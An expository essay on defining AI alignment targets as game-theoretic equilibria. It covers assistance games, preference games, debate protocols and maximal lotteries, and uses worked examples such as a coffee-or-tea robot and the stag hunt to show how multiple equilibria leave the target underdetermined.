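# Alignment targets defined as game equilibria, and what happens when the equilibrium is not unique

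## Defining desired behaviour as the solution of a game

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It usually needs a target, meaning a description of the behaviour that training should produce. Developers often write the target as a reward function, a score for the system to maximise. A smaller body of work defines the target as the solution of a game. Researchers specify the players, what each can do and what each stands to gain, and the desired behaviour is the way of playing that game theory gives as the solution. Many games have several solutions. The definition then fits several behaviours, and something outside it determines which one a developer ends up building.

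### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a rule for what a player does in every situation it may face. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A strategy is mixed if it involves chance and pure if it does not. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed throw loses to an opponent who expects it, so a careful player chooses at random, with each throw equally likely.

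The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one, provided the players may randomise. The proof uses a rule that takes any combination of strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would give that player a higher payoff than it currently gets. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some combination unchanged, which can happen only if no player has a better strategy to shift to. The proof does not limit the number of equilibria.

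A Stackelberg equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium in that one player moves first. This player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and responds optimally. The leader chooses the commitment that gives it the highest payoff given that response. This model fits software rather well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which studies a user consulting several AI providers, treats fixing a model's weights and deploying it as such a commitment.

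The Stackelberg definition has a small gap when the follower has more than one best response. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, that the definition assumes one has been selected. Suppose a leader can take a safe option worth 1, or a risky one after which the follower decides whether the leader gets 2 or 0. The follower's own payoff is the same either way, so it doesn't determine the follower's choice. The leader should take the risk if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and should take the safe option otherwise.

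### Equilibria as alignment targets

Some alignment researchers define the target of alignment as the equilibrium of a game. In their survey, Cai and colleagues mainly consider a game in which two language-model policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. They add a penalty for moving away from a starting model (the KL penalty, which the theorems on human preferences depend on), and they consider only policies that can produce exactly the responses the starting model can. Under these assumptions the game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. They interpret that policy "as the aligned policy" because no rival can beat it. Without the penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of all comparisons against any other policy. This definition of alignment doesn't refer to a hidden utility function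 that the system should maximise.

Other papers extend the idea. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the two players move in sequence. A leader answers, a follower sees the answer and improves on it, and the target is the Stackelberg equilibrium of their game. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) considers a community of language models, whose alignment target "emerges as the rational choice" of the models as they interact. It proposes computing the equilibrium and then changing the models' environment until the equilibrium improves.

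Proposals of this type fall into four kinds, which differ in who plays and what they play for.

In an assistance game, a human who knows the goal and a machine that does not know it receive the same payoff. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this game as a formal definition of the alignment problem. The solution is the best joint policy for the human and the machine.

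The survey describes preference games, in which two policies compete. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) makes the Nash equilibrium of such a game the training objective. The standard method instead fits a reward model to people's choices and maximises the reward it predicts.

Proof and debate games use argument to get reliable answers from untrusted systems. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes games in which a capable prover argues for an answer and a weaker, trusted verifier decides whether to accept it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) is about debate, in which two AI systems argue and human judgement supplies the reward.

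Bargaining proposals define a system's target as the terms that people with different values would accept from a fair starting position. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this approach contractualist, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) turns it into a prompt that asks a language model to simulate the negotiation. The terms depend on the disagreement point, which is the set of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement. A designer must specify this point, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that designers usually leave it implicit.

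### The drink example

A small assistance game shows the problem. A person wants either coffee or tea, each with probability one half, and presses a left or a right button. A robot sees which button was pressed, but doesn't know which drink the person wants, and serves a drink. Both receive 1 if the drink is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The buttons have no labels, so their meaning has to come from the players' strategies. Both players receive the same payoff, and the table gives its expected value for the relevant combinations of strategies.

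| Person's rule | Robot serves coffee on left, tea on right | Robot serves tea on left, coffee on right | Robot always serves coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for coffee, right for tea | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left for tea, right for coffee | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the cells have a payoff of 1. Each is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can improve on a payoff of 1. Each is also a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both players use it. If the person follows one convention and the robot follows the other, the person always gets the wrong drink. That is worse than having no buttons, because a robot that guessed would be right half the time.

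The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium. If the person always presses left, the press carries no information, and the robot can do no better than guess. If the robot always serves coffee, the person has no reason to press one button over the other. Each rule is therefore a best response to the other, and the pair pays 0.5. Economists call this kind of uninformative equilibrium a babbling equilibrium. The other two cells in the bottom row also pay 0.5 but are not equilibria, because the robot's choice there depends on the button, so the person could raise the payoff to 1 by using the buttons to signal what they want.

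Suppose the robot's maker commits to a rule for the robot by publishing it, and the person reads the rule before acting. Committing to "always coffee" yields 0.5 and committing to either convention yields 1, so commitment rules out the uninformative equilibrium. It doesn't determine which convention to choose, because both give the maker the same payoff.

### The stag hunt

In the drink game, both players consider the two conventions equally good and babbling worse. The stag hunt, which goes back to a story by Rousseau, adds risk. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs: two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0.

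Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched alone would get 0 instead of 3. Both hunters prefer the first. But a hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with probability p expects 4p from hunting stag, which exceeds 3 only when p is above three quarters. As Skyrms remarks, a player who thinks the other equally likely to choose either would hunt hare, which makes hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, a term used in rules for choosing among equilibria. Rational players can still hunt stag together, but they need what he calls "a measure of trust".

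### How uniqueness fails

These examples differ in the problems a second equilibrium creates for the person who wrote the specification. The problems are mildest in a case neither example contains, the two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, and combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. Nash called this the interchangeability condition and reserved the word "solvable" for games that meet it.

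A preference game without a penalty is equivalent to a zero-sum game because its payoffs sum to a constant. For some prompts, people might split evenly between a direct answer and a polite refusal, and prefer either to a vague reply. Always answering, always refusing, and tossing a coin between the two are then all equilibrium policies. Two developers can independently compute different equilibria, and both keep the full guarantee that no rival policy beats theirs. Users would notice the difference, but the definition doesn't determine which equilibrium to choose because the payoffs are equal. A developer who cares about the difference has to add a further criterion.

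Conventions are a harder case. They have equal values, but a strategy from one does not form an equilibrium with a strategy from another. In his paper, Nash gives the example of a game in which two players gain 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they do not, and he marks it "unsolvable". The game has a third equilibrium, in which each player tosses a coin, with an expected payoff of −4.5. The coin toss is also the strategy with the best worst case, so −4.5 is the highest expected payoff a cautious player can guarantee.

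As a specification, "the robot's half of an optimal pair" therefore describes two robots with opposite behaviour, each perfect for one population of users and useless for another. Neither robot is better overall, so a developer needs more information about the person to choose between them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They write that finding an optimal policy pair "is not the same as 'solving'" the game, since a real system has to cope with coordination problems and with uncertainty about the other player's strategy. In a footnote, they leave the case of several optimal pairs to future work.

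Equilibria can also differ in value, as in the stag hunt, or in the drink game, where babbling is worse than either convention. A specification that requires only an equilibrium then allows behaviour that everyone involved would reject. The natural test, checking whether any player could gain by changing strategy alone, does not detect the problem, because neither hare hunter could. The developer can instead specify "the best equilibrium". This fixes the specification in a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same payoff and so agree on what is best. It helps less with training, because a process that improves one player at a time can stop at hare as easily as at stag. When the players' interests differ, there may be no equilibrium that they all rank first.

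Some inferior equilibria persist only because players are indifferent between their options. In an example from Nash, both players receive 1 if both pick their first option and 0 otherwise. Both picking the second option is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone still receives 0, and Nash offers it as a case of instability. Babbling in the drink game depends on the same kind of tie. Hare hunting does not, because a hunter who switches alone loses 3. A rule that excludes equilibria that depend on indifference may therefore remove the drink game's bad equilibrium while leaving the stag hunt's in place.

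### Some equilibrium, or every equilibrium

In the drink game, at least one equilibrium gives the person the right drink every time, but not every equilibrium does. Papers on alignment games prove both kinds of claim, that some equilibrium has a property and that all of them do, and what a developer can conclude depends on which one a paper proves.

Suppose training ends in an equilibrium, as hoped. If every equilibrium is good, the trained system is good. If only some equilibria are good, the trained system may not be, because the theorem shows only that good behaviour would persist if training reached it. In the stag hunt, for example, the hunters could settle on catching the stag together or on hunting hares separately, since both are equilibria. To guarantee a good outcome, the developer also needs a selection argument, which is a reason to expect training to reach a good equilibrium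 rather than a bad one. That reason might come from a rule built into the training procedure or from the dynamics of learning.

Anil and colleagues study eight versions of their game, which vary the order of moves and when the players learn the question. For each version, they ask whether being an equilibrium is necessary for a reliable proof protocol and whether it is sufficient. If it is necessary, every reliable protocol is an equilibrium, so the good outcome is at least among the solutions. If it is sufficient, every equilibrium is a reliable protocol. When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously and see the question afterwards, being an equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient, because there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover completely, as in the earlier example of the babbling robot.

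Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopt the stronger requirement, defining a debate protocol as successful if "every equilibrium of the game" leads the answering system to be correct on almost all questions. Economists who design auctions and voting rules call this requirement full implementation.

The demand is strict, but Collina and colleagues meet it for a user who consults several AI providers, none of which shares the user's interests. Their condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions is close to the user's own. Their example is a doctor who consults diagnostic models, each built to promote both good treatment and one drug company's products. The biases differ, and if all the relevant companies take part, they cancel in the average. The theorem then covers every equilibrium, so it doesn't matter to the user which one the providers settle on. Whenever a perfectly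 aligned model could have led the user to the best action, competition among the misaligned models also does so, or nearly so.

Some results fall between the two claims because they hold for a favoured class of equilibria. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies an alignment game with more than two players and proves a worst-case guarantee for every symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which all players use the same policy. The game can also have asymmetric equilibria. In a three-player instance, all three players giving answer A is an equilibrium, and so is two giving A while the third gives B. Symmetry serves here as the selection argument, which is fairly natural if a single developer trains one policy against copies of itself but would be less so if three companies trained three models.

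A theorem about every equilibrium covers only strategies that are in equilibrium with each other. In the drink game, every equilibrium has a payoff of 1 once the uninformative ones are excluded. But a person who learned on one maker's robot and then uses another's may still get the wrong drink every time, because in that case the person's strategy and the new robot's are not in equilibrium. Mixing strategies from different equilibria is harmless in a zero-sum game, where equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, but in a common-payoff game somebody has to make sure that both strategies come from the same equilibrium.

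Which solutions "every equilibrium" covers also depends on the equilibrium concept the researcher chooses. In the example above, letting the robot's maker commit first removed a bad solution without changing any payoffs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, lists the choice of concept among its open problems. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, aims to direct strategic AI agents "to desirable equilibria". AISI asks how robust alignment proposals are to different equilibrium concepts, and which solution concepts are correct for interactions between AI systems. It also asks how varied and stable the equilibria are when an AI system chooses what information to reveal, and whether debate has different equilibria when the players' reasoning has limits other than computing time. AISI suggests that subgame perfection,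 a standard refinement that discards equilibria resting on threats a player would not carry out, may be too narrow for AI systems, which might be able to commit credibly to such threats, for instance by sharing some of their code.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Proofs can establish how many equilibria a game has and whether all of them are good, for idealised players and under stated assumptions. When there are several, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "the theory alone does not predict which will occur". Refinements and selection rules pick out an equilibrium, but their usefulness depends on how strong the reasons are for thinking that players or developers follow them. Mathematical work on learning dynamics derives where a given process ends up, usually for games far smaller than the training of a language model. Laboratory experiments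 record what people do when money depends on coordinating, which is relevant because every assistance game includes a human player, but the games tested are mostly simple. Training runs with learning agents and tests on language models come closest to the systems in question, but their results may not carry over to the next model or set-up. Nash was already comparing theory with play in 1951, when he noted that empirical tests of a game whose players prefer opposite equilibria tended towards one of them.

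## Theorems on assistance games with several optimal conventions

The robot that serves coffee or tea plays a very small assistance game. Larger games run for many steps, and the person's actions in them can do useful work as well as send a signal. Researchers have proved results on how to compute the best joint policy, how two separate learners can approach it, and when one round of reasoning is enough to find it. These results handle ties between conventions by giving the person and the robot something in common beforehand, and they differ mainly in what the two share.

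### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an assistance game a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. It has a set S of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions. A parameter θ, whose possible values form a set Θ, represents what the human wants. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

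The game begins with a starting state and θ drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions, and then see each other's actions. The human's policy maps θ and the history of states and actions to an action, while the robot's policy depends only on the history. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair gives a higher expected sum of discounted rewards.

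The name CIRL comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a machine watches someone perform a task and infers a reward that would make the behaviour optimal. IRL treats the person as an expert who acts as if alone. In a CIRL game, the person gains when the robot learns θ, and so has a reason to teach it.

### One planner for two players

Planning problems with several decision-makers who know different things are usually too hard to solve exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a CIRL game reduces to an easier problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker plans without seeing the whole state.

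That decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a decision rule for the human, which lists an action for every possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for the true θ. Because the coordinator knows the rule, the human's action is evidence about θ, and the coordinator uses it to update a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. The theorem shows that the coordinator can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the original game. So at least one optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

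In the drink game, the coordinator has four decision rules to choose from, and the two that form conventions tie for best. A planning program returns one of the two, depending on how its code breaks ties. This is harmless in the reduction because the coordinator gives both players matching instructions, but a real person receives no instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the reduction assumes a designer can program both actors, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They leave to future work both the case of several optimal pairs and the process by which two independent actors arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

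Later work made the planning much faster but did not break the tie. The number of decision rules grows exponentially with the number of possible θ, which limited the coordinator method to tiny games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) avoids searching over the rules. The human knows θ, and the planner has the robot's response to each action, so it can compute the human's best action directly. In a cooking game with three recipes, this cut the time to find an exact solution from about 395 seconds to about 0.1 seconds. The planner now searches over the robot's plans, and in the drink game "coffee on left, tea on right" still ties with its mirror image.

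### Paperclips and staples

A robot that acts on its belief about θ needs to know which policy the human is following, because the same action can indicate different values of θ under different policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Its best choice depends only on the average value of θ under its belief. It should make 90 staples if the average is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

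Suppose the person makes two staples. If their policy is to do so whenever θ is below 1/3, the robot should estimate θ at 1/6; if the threshold is 1/2, it should estimate θ at 1/4. The robot cannot determine from the action alone which estimate is right.

A person working alone would use a cut-off of one half, and IRL assumes that they do. A robot that expects this cut-off will take one of each to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, and will make 50 of each. Suppose θ is actually 0.49. If the person makes two staples, these are worth 1.02 to them, and the robot adds 90 staples worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, these are worth 1, and the robot adds items worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains them 4.1 on the robot's. More generally, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to a total of 51, so the person should make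 one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Acting as if no robot existed is therefore not the best response to a robot that expects the person to act that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach rather than to demonstrate expertly.

In the same game, the signals themselves affect the payoff, so reversing their meanings gives a worse equilibrium. Suppose the robot takes two paperclips as a request for staples, and two staples as a request for paperclips. A person who values only staples then does best to make two worthless paperclips and collect 90 staples. The robot's reading is correct given this behaviour, so the backwards convention is an equilibrium. Its average payoff is about 68.3, against 69.3 for the sensible convention, so the two are not tied. A planner looking for the best pair of policies would never return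 the backwards convention, but two players already using it would stay with it.

### Teaching and reading as a fixed point

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) try to replace the coordinator with a cognitive science model of how people teach. The human is pedagogic, meaning they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and the robot is pragmatic, meaning it interprets those actions as chosen partly to teach it.

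In the model, the human picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action, given θ and the robot's current belief about θ, and β measures how reliably the human picks the best action. The robot uses the same formula to update its belief by Bayes' rule. This makes the definition circular, since Q depends on the robot's future beliefs and those beliefs depend on Q. A solution is a fixed point, where the human's choice probabilities and the robot's belief updates are each correct given the other. Fisac and colleagues compute it backwards from the last step of the task.

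In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and β set to 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a pair that followed ordinary IRL. With a very erratic human (β of 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. The simulated human followed the model in every run, so these numbers measure how well the pair performs once both players are at the fixed point, not how likely a real person is to reach it.

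Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than one fixed point. In their example, a person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours and reversing them both satisfy the equations, though matching feels natural. They expect people to converge on whichever solution stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, and they leave modelling this to future research.

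Some signals in these solutions don't stand out the way colours do. In one of Fisac and colleagues' scenarios, a person who waits instead of adding spinach tells the robot that they want soup rather than salad. In the solution Malik and colleagues computed for a different pair of recipes, a person waits if they want a sandwich and adds tomatoes if they want soup. Waiting contributes to no recipe, so its meaning depends entirely on what the person would have done if they had wanted the other dish.

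Cooperative inference, a closely related model of teachers and learners, defines the role of the starting point exactly. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017), the starting point is a table of how well each possible message fits each possible meaning. The learner rescales the table so that, for each message, the probabilities of the meanings sum to one. The teacher then rescales the result so that, for each meaning, the probabilities of the messages sum to one, and the two steps repeat. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) identifies this process as Sinkhorn scaling, a standard procedure for matrices.

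Suppose that one button is labelled "hot drink", which fits coffee and tea, and the other is labelled "tea". Taken literally, "hot drink" leaves the robot at 50% for coffee. But a person who wanted tea would have had a clearer button to press, so one round of such reasoning moves the robot to 75%, and further rounds move it to 83%, then 88%, with certainty as the limit. If the buttons have no labels, every entry in the table of how well each button fits each drink is the same, so rescaling changes nothing and the process stays at the uninformative equilibrium. The recursion can only sharpen a difference that both players already see. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) states more generally that the solution, if it exists, depends only on the initial table. The argument works only if the players share that table.

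They also both have to reason this way. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, point out that a robot may not know whether a person is teaching or just doing the task. They prove that in any common-payoff game, a robot that reads actions literally is more robust to being wrong about whether the person is teaching. In simulations by Malik and colleagues, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught, about 70% with a rational human who did not teach, and about 40% with an erratic human who did not teach.

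### Learning a convention with guarantees

A person and an assistant who interact repeatedly could learn a convention instead of deducing one. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with a proof that this works. In each of the T rounds of their game, the human sees a preference θ, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees.

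Their measure of success, assistance regret, compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences:

α × (total reward of the best pair in hindsight) − (total reward the players received).

The factor α is at most 1 and sets how demanding the comparison is. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least α times that of the best pair. The measure is neutral between conventions. In the drink game, players who settle on either convention do as well as the best pair from then on.

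The first of two obstacles is computational, because the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the size of the game and the players cannot compare them all. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that it is enough to choose the assistant's policy, since the human can then respond optimally. An assistant's policy is a list of pairs, each matching a human action with a response, and its value for a given θ is the reward of the best pair on the list. This value is submodular, which means that the gain from adding a pair can shrink but never grow as the list gets longer. Known methods for submodular problems solve a smoothed version and round the solution at random, and they achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value.

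No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve if it may sometimes miss a "yes" but never reports a false one. Most computer scientists believe RP is smaller than NP. The proof uses maximum coverage, the problem of choosing the k sets from a collection that together contain the most elements. In the corresponding assistance game, the elements are the human's possible preferences and the sets are the assistant's possible actions. The human has k signals, and both players get a reward of 1 whenever the assistant picks a set that contains the preference. The assistant can respond to k signals with at most k different sets, so the best joint policy also gives the best coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that finding coverage better than 1 − 1/e of the optimum is NP-hard. This is a worst-case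 result about large games, and a computer can still solve the drink game exactly.

Coordination is the other obstacle. The human's algorithm is to privately run a planner, which proposes a joint policy from the preferences observed so far, and to play the human half of that policy. The assistant runs a general-purpose learning algorithm, with a separate copy for each human action, and needs to know only its own options and the rewards. Their combined regret is at most the planner's regret plus the regret the assistant incurs by relearning each time the planner changes the policy, plus a small term for chance. So the human should change policy rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. If the planner switches policies only about √T times, total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4).

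A second pair of algorithms reduces this to roughly T^(1/2), the best possible rate. Before the game, the players agree on a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, and share a random string of actions. When the planner switches, the human plays the string as an alert, then spells out the new policy in code. With two buttons and a million rounds, the alert takes 40 presses and the policy two more. The string is long enough that the human is unlikely to produce it by accident. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds with the code and sixteen times as many without it. But the code is itself a convention, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players without one can reach the faster rate.

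These theorems solve much of the problem that the 2016 paper deferred. Two learners with no shared planner and, in the slower version, no shared code, provably end up coordinating reasonably well. How well depends on the game. If a person wants coffee and tea equally often, the guarantee rules out permanent babbling, because babbling earns 0.5 per round and the guaranteed level approaches 0.63. If the person wants coffee three times in four, a robot can satisfy the guarantee by ignoring the buttons and always serving coffee, which earns 0.75.

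The larger limitation is that the human must follow an algorithm too, which involves remembering every past preference, solving an optimisation problem with random sampling, and rounding the result. People don't order drinks this way. Part of the guarantee still holds if the human doesn't follow the algorithm. The assistant's algorithm does nearly as well as the best response to any human policy that seldom changes, so the assistant will learn a convention that the person keeps to. But that convention has to be useful, and the assistant has to see an accurate reward after every round. People also adjust to their assistants while the assistants adjust to them, and *NestRL* (2026) warns that in games with several conventions this mutual adaptation may not settle on a joint solution.

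The proofs also require that preferences do not depend on earlier play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that regret can grow in proportion to T if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the history. Their example has three possible preferences and two signals. Because the players randomise independently, they will always get some preference right at most half the time, and the adversary picks that one. The best pair in hindsight would have been right at least two thirds of the time.

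### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) require less of the human in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They identify games in which a short chain of reasoning is enough to find an optimal pair. The chain starts from a person who acts as if alone. A literal robot interprets actions on that assumption, a teaching person anticipates the literal robot, and a pragmatic robot, the only one actually built, anticipates the teaching person.

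Their example is a building task in which two blocks are already stacked. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block and then the robot does. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 0.2. If the person places a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the first shape rises only to one third, because it expects someone who wanted the other shape to do the same half the time. It therefore puts its own block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side. Either way, the robot completes the wrong shape. This happens whenever the initial probability is below one third, however rational the robot takes the person to be.

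The pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted the other shape would have put a block on top, because the literal robot reliably follows a top block with a side block. It concludes that a side block means the two-side shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the pair reached this way is optimal if each goal ends up with distinct actions and signalling does not reduce the team's reward. Checking these conditions and computing the pair takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

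The literal robot's failure in this example is an equilibrium. The person gets the wrong shape whatever they do, so they have nothing to gain by changing, and the robot is responding correctly to its belief. The reasoning gets past this equilibrium because the literal robot is assumed to make occasional mistakes. With a small chance that a mistake produces the right shape, a person who wants the two-side shape strictly prefers to start at the side, so starting there comes to signal that shape. Lazarski and Fisac note that the effect might vanish if the literal robot made no errors.

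In a footnote, they also describe the person who acts as if alone as the shared focal point for breaking ties between conventions. This is more natural to share than a code or a planner, since anyone who knows the task can work out how a person would do it alone. But that person's behavior has to differ at least slightly between goals. A person alone with two unlabelled buttons has no reason to press either, so the literal robot learns nothing, the teaching person has nothing to exploit, and the algorithm reports that its conditions fail.

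Lazarski and Fisac disagree with Milli and Dragan about how much a wrong model of the person matters. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not people mean to teach, and so gives them more control over the outcome. This is clearly true in the block task, because no action could have redirected the literal robot. Both claims can hold, because Milli and Dragan's theorem is about the expected payoff when the robot has the wrong model.

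### Inferring values from equilibrium play

A designer who tries to avoid these difficulties by inferring values from people who already coordinate well still has to know which equilibrium those people are in. Someone who sees a person always press left and a robot always serve coffee, and who assumes that the two are playing optimally, will conclude that the person always wants coffee. But the pair may be in a babbling equilibrium, where the person presses left whatever they want and the robot serves coffee whatever they press.

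Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for games in which each player has a separate reward. They characterise all the rewards that would make the observed behaviour a Nash equilibrium. If an observer sees two hunters choose stag, the only constraint on the rewards is that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The observer learns nothing about the rewards when the other hunts hare. One reward that fits gives each hunter 2 if both choose stag, 0 if they choose differently, and −1 if both choose hare. Under that reward, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the game no longer has the risk that defines a stag hunt. A robot that relied on this reward would expect people to hunt stag even with an unreliable partner.

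Ordinary IRL is also ambiguous, but its optimal policies all have the same value, while different equilibria of a game can have different values. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring that a reward be consistent with every equilibrium of the true game. This narrows the set of possible rewards, but computing even one equilibrium can be intractable.

Their main proposal is to assume that players receive a bonus for randomising, which they say makes the equilibrium unique. This is true only if the bonus is large enough. In Skyrms's stag hunt, if the bonus has a weight of 0.2, two hunters who each choose stag about 99% of the time are in equilibrium, and so are two who almost never choose it. At a weight of 0.5, only the hare-hunting equilibrium remains.

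Even when the equilibrium is unique, the rewards cannot be inferred from it. A player's behaviour depends on each action's average reward across the other player's possible actions, and many different reward functions give the same averages. Freihaut and Ramponi recover the reward up to a constant by assuming that the game is zero-sum and that the reward is a sum of separate terms for the two players' actions. Their result does not apply to assistance games, which are not zero-sum.

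## Theorems on games over human preferences

Unlike assistance games, preference games are constant-sum, so their equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. The mismatch between a person and a robot in the drink game therefore can't occur here. In some cases, though, the theorems don't determine which policy a developer gets.

### The preference game and the maximal lottery

Munos and colleagues start from a preference model. For a given prompt, P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. The probabilities for the two orders sum to 1, and a response scores 1/2 against itself. Two players each choose a policy, which here is a probability distribution over responses. The first player's payoff, P(π ≻ π′), is the average of P(y ≻ y′) when y comes from its policy π and y′ comes from the other player's policy π′. The second player gets the remainder.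 Nash learning from human feedback aims for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

Because the players are in identical positions, that worst case is exactly 1/2.

Voting theorists had already studied these equilibria under the name maximal lotteries. For each pair of candidates, they compute the majority margin, which is the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over candidates whose expected margin against every other distribution is zero or more. A win rate is one half plus half the margin, so the equilibrium policies of the win-rate game are the maximal lotteries. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove this equivalence and extend it to people who are indifferent between two responses,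 including when a labelling task forces them to choose and they pick at random.

The solution can differ from what standard training produces. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always picks blue. A standard reward model instead ranks responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. Across the five rankings, red wins seven pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so a policy that maximises the reward picks red.

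Sometimes no response beats all the others by majority vote. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

Let r, b and g be the probabilities that a maximal lottery assigns to red, blue and green. Against an opponent who always plays red, the lottery gains when it draws green and loses when it draws blue, so g must be at least b. Similarly, r ≥ g must hold against blue, and b ≥ r against green. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the unique maximal lottery picks each colour with probability 1/3.

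### When there is only one solution

If one response beats every other response head to head by a strict majority, the only solution is the policy that always gives that response. Any policy that sometimes gives a different response loses to it. Voting theorists call such a response a Condorcet winner.

The solution is usually unique even without a majority winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) relies on a 1997 theorem by Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, which shows that a symmetric zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium if all its payoffs off the diagonal are odd whole numbers. If the number of voters is odd and none are indifferent, the votes on the two sides of any comparison add up to an odd number, so the difference between them is also odd and the theorem applies.

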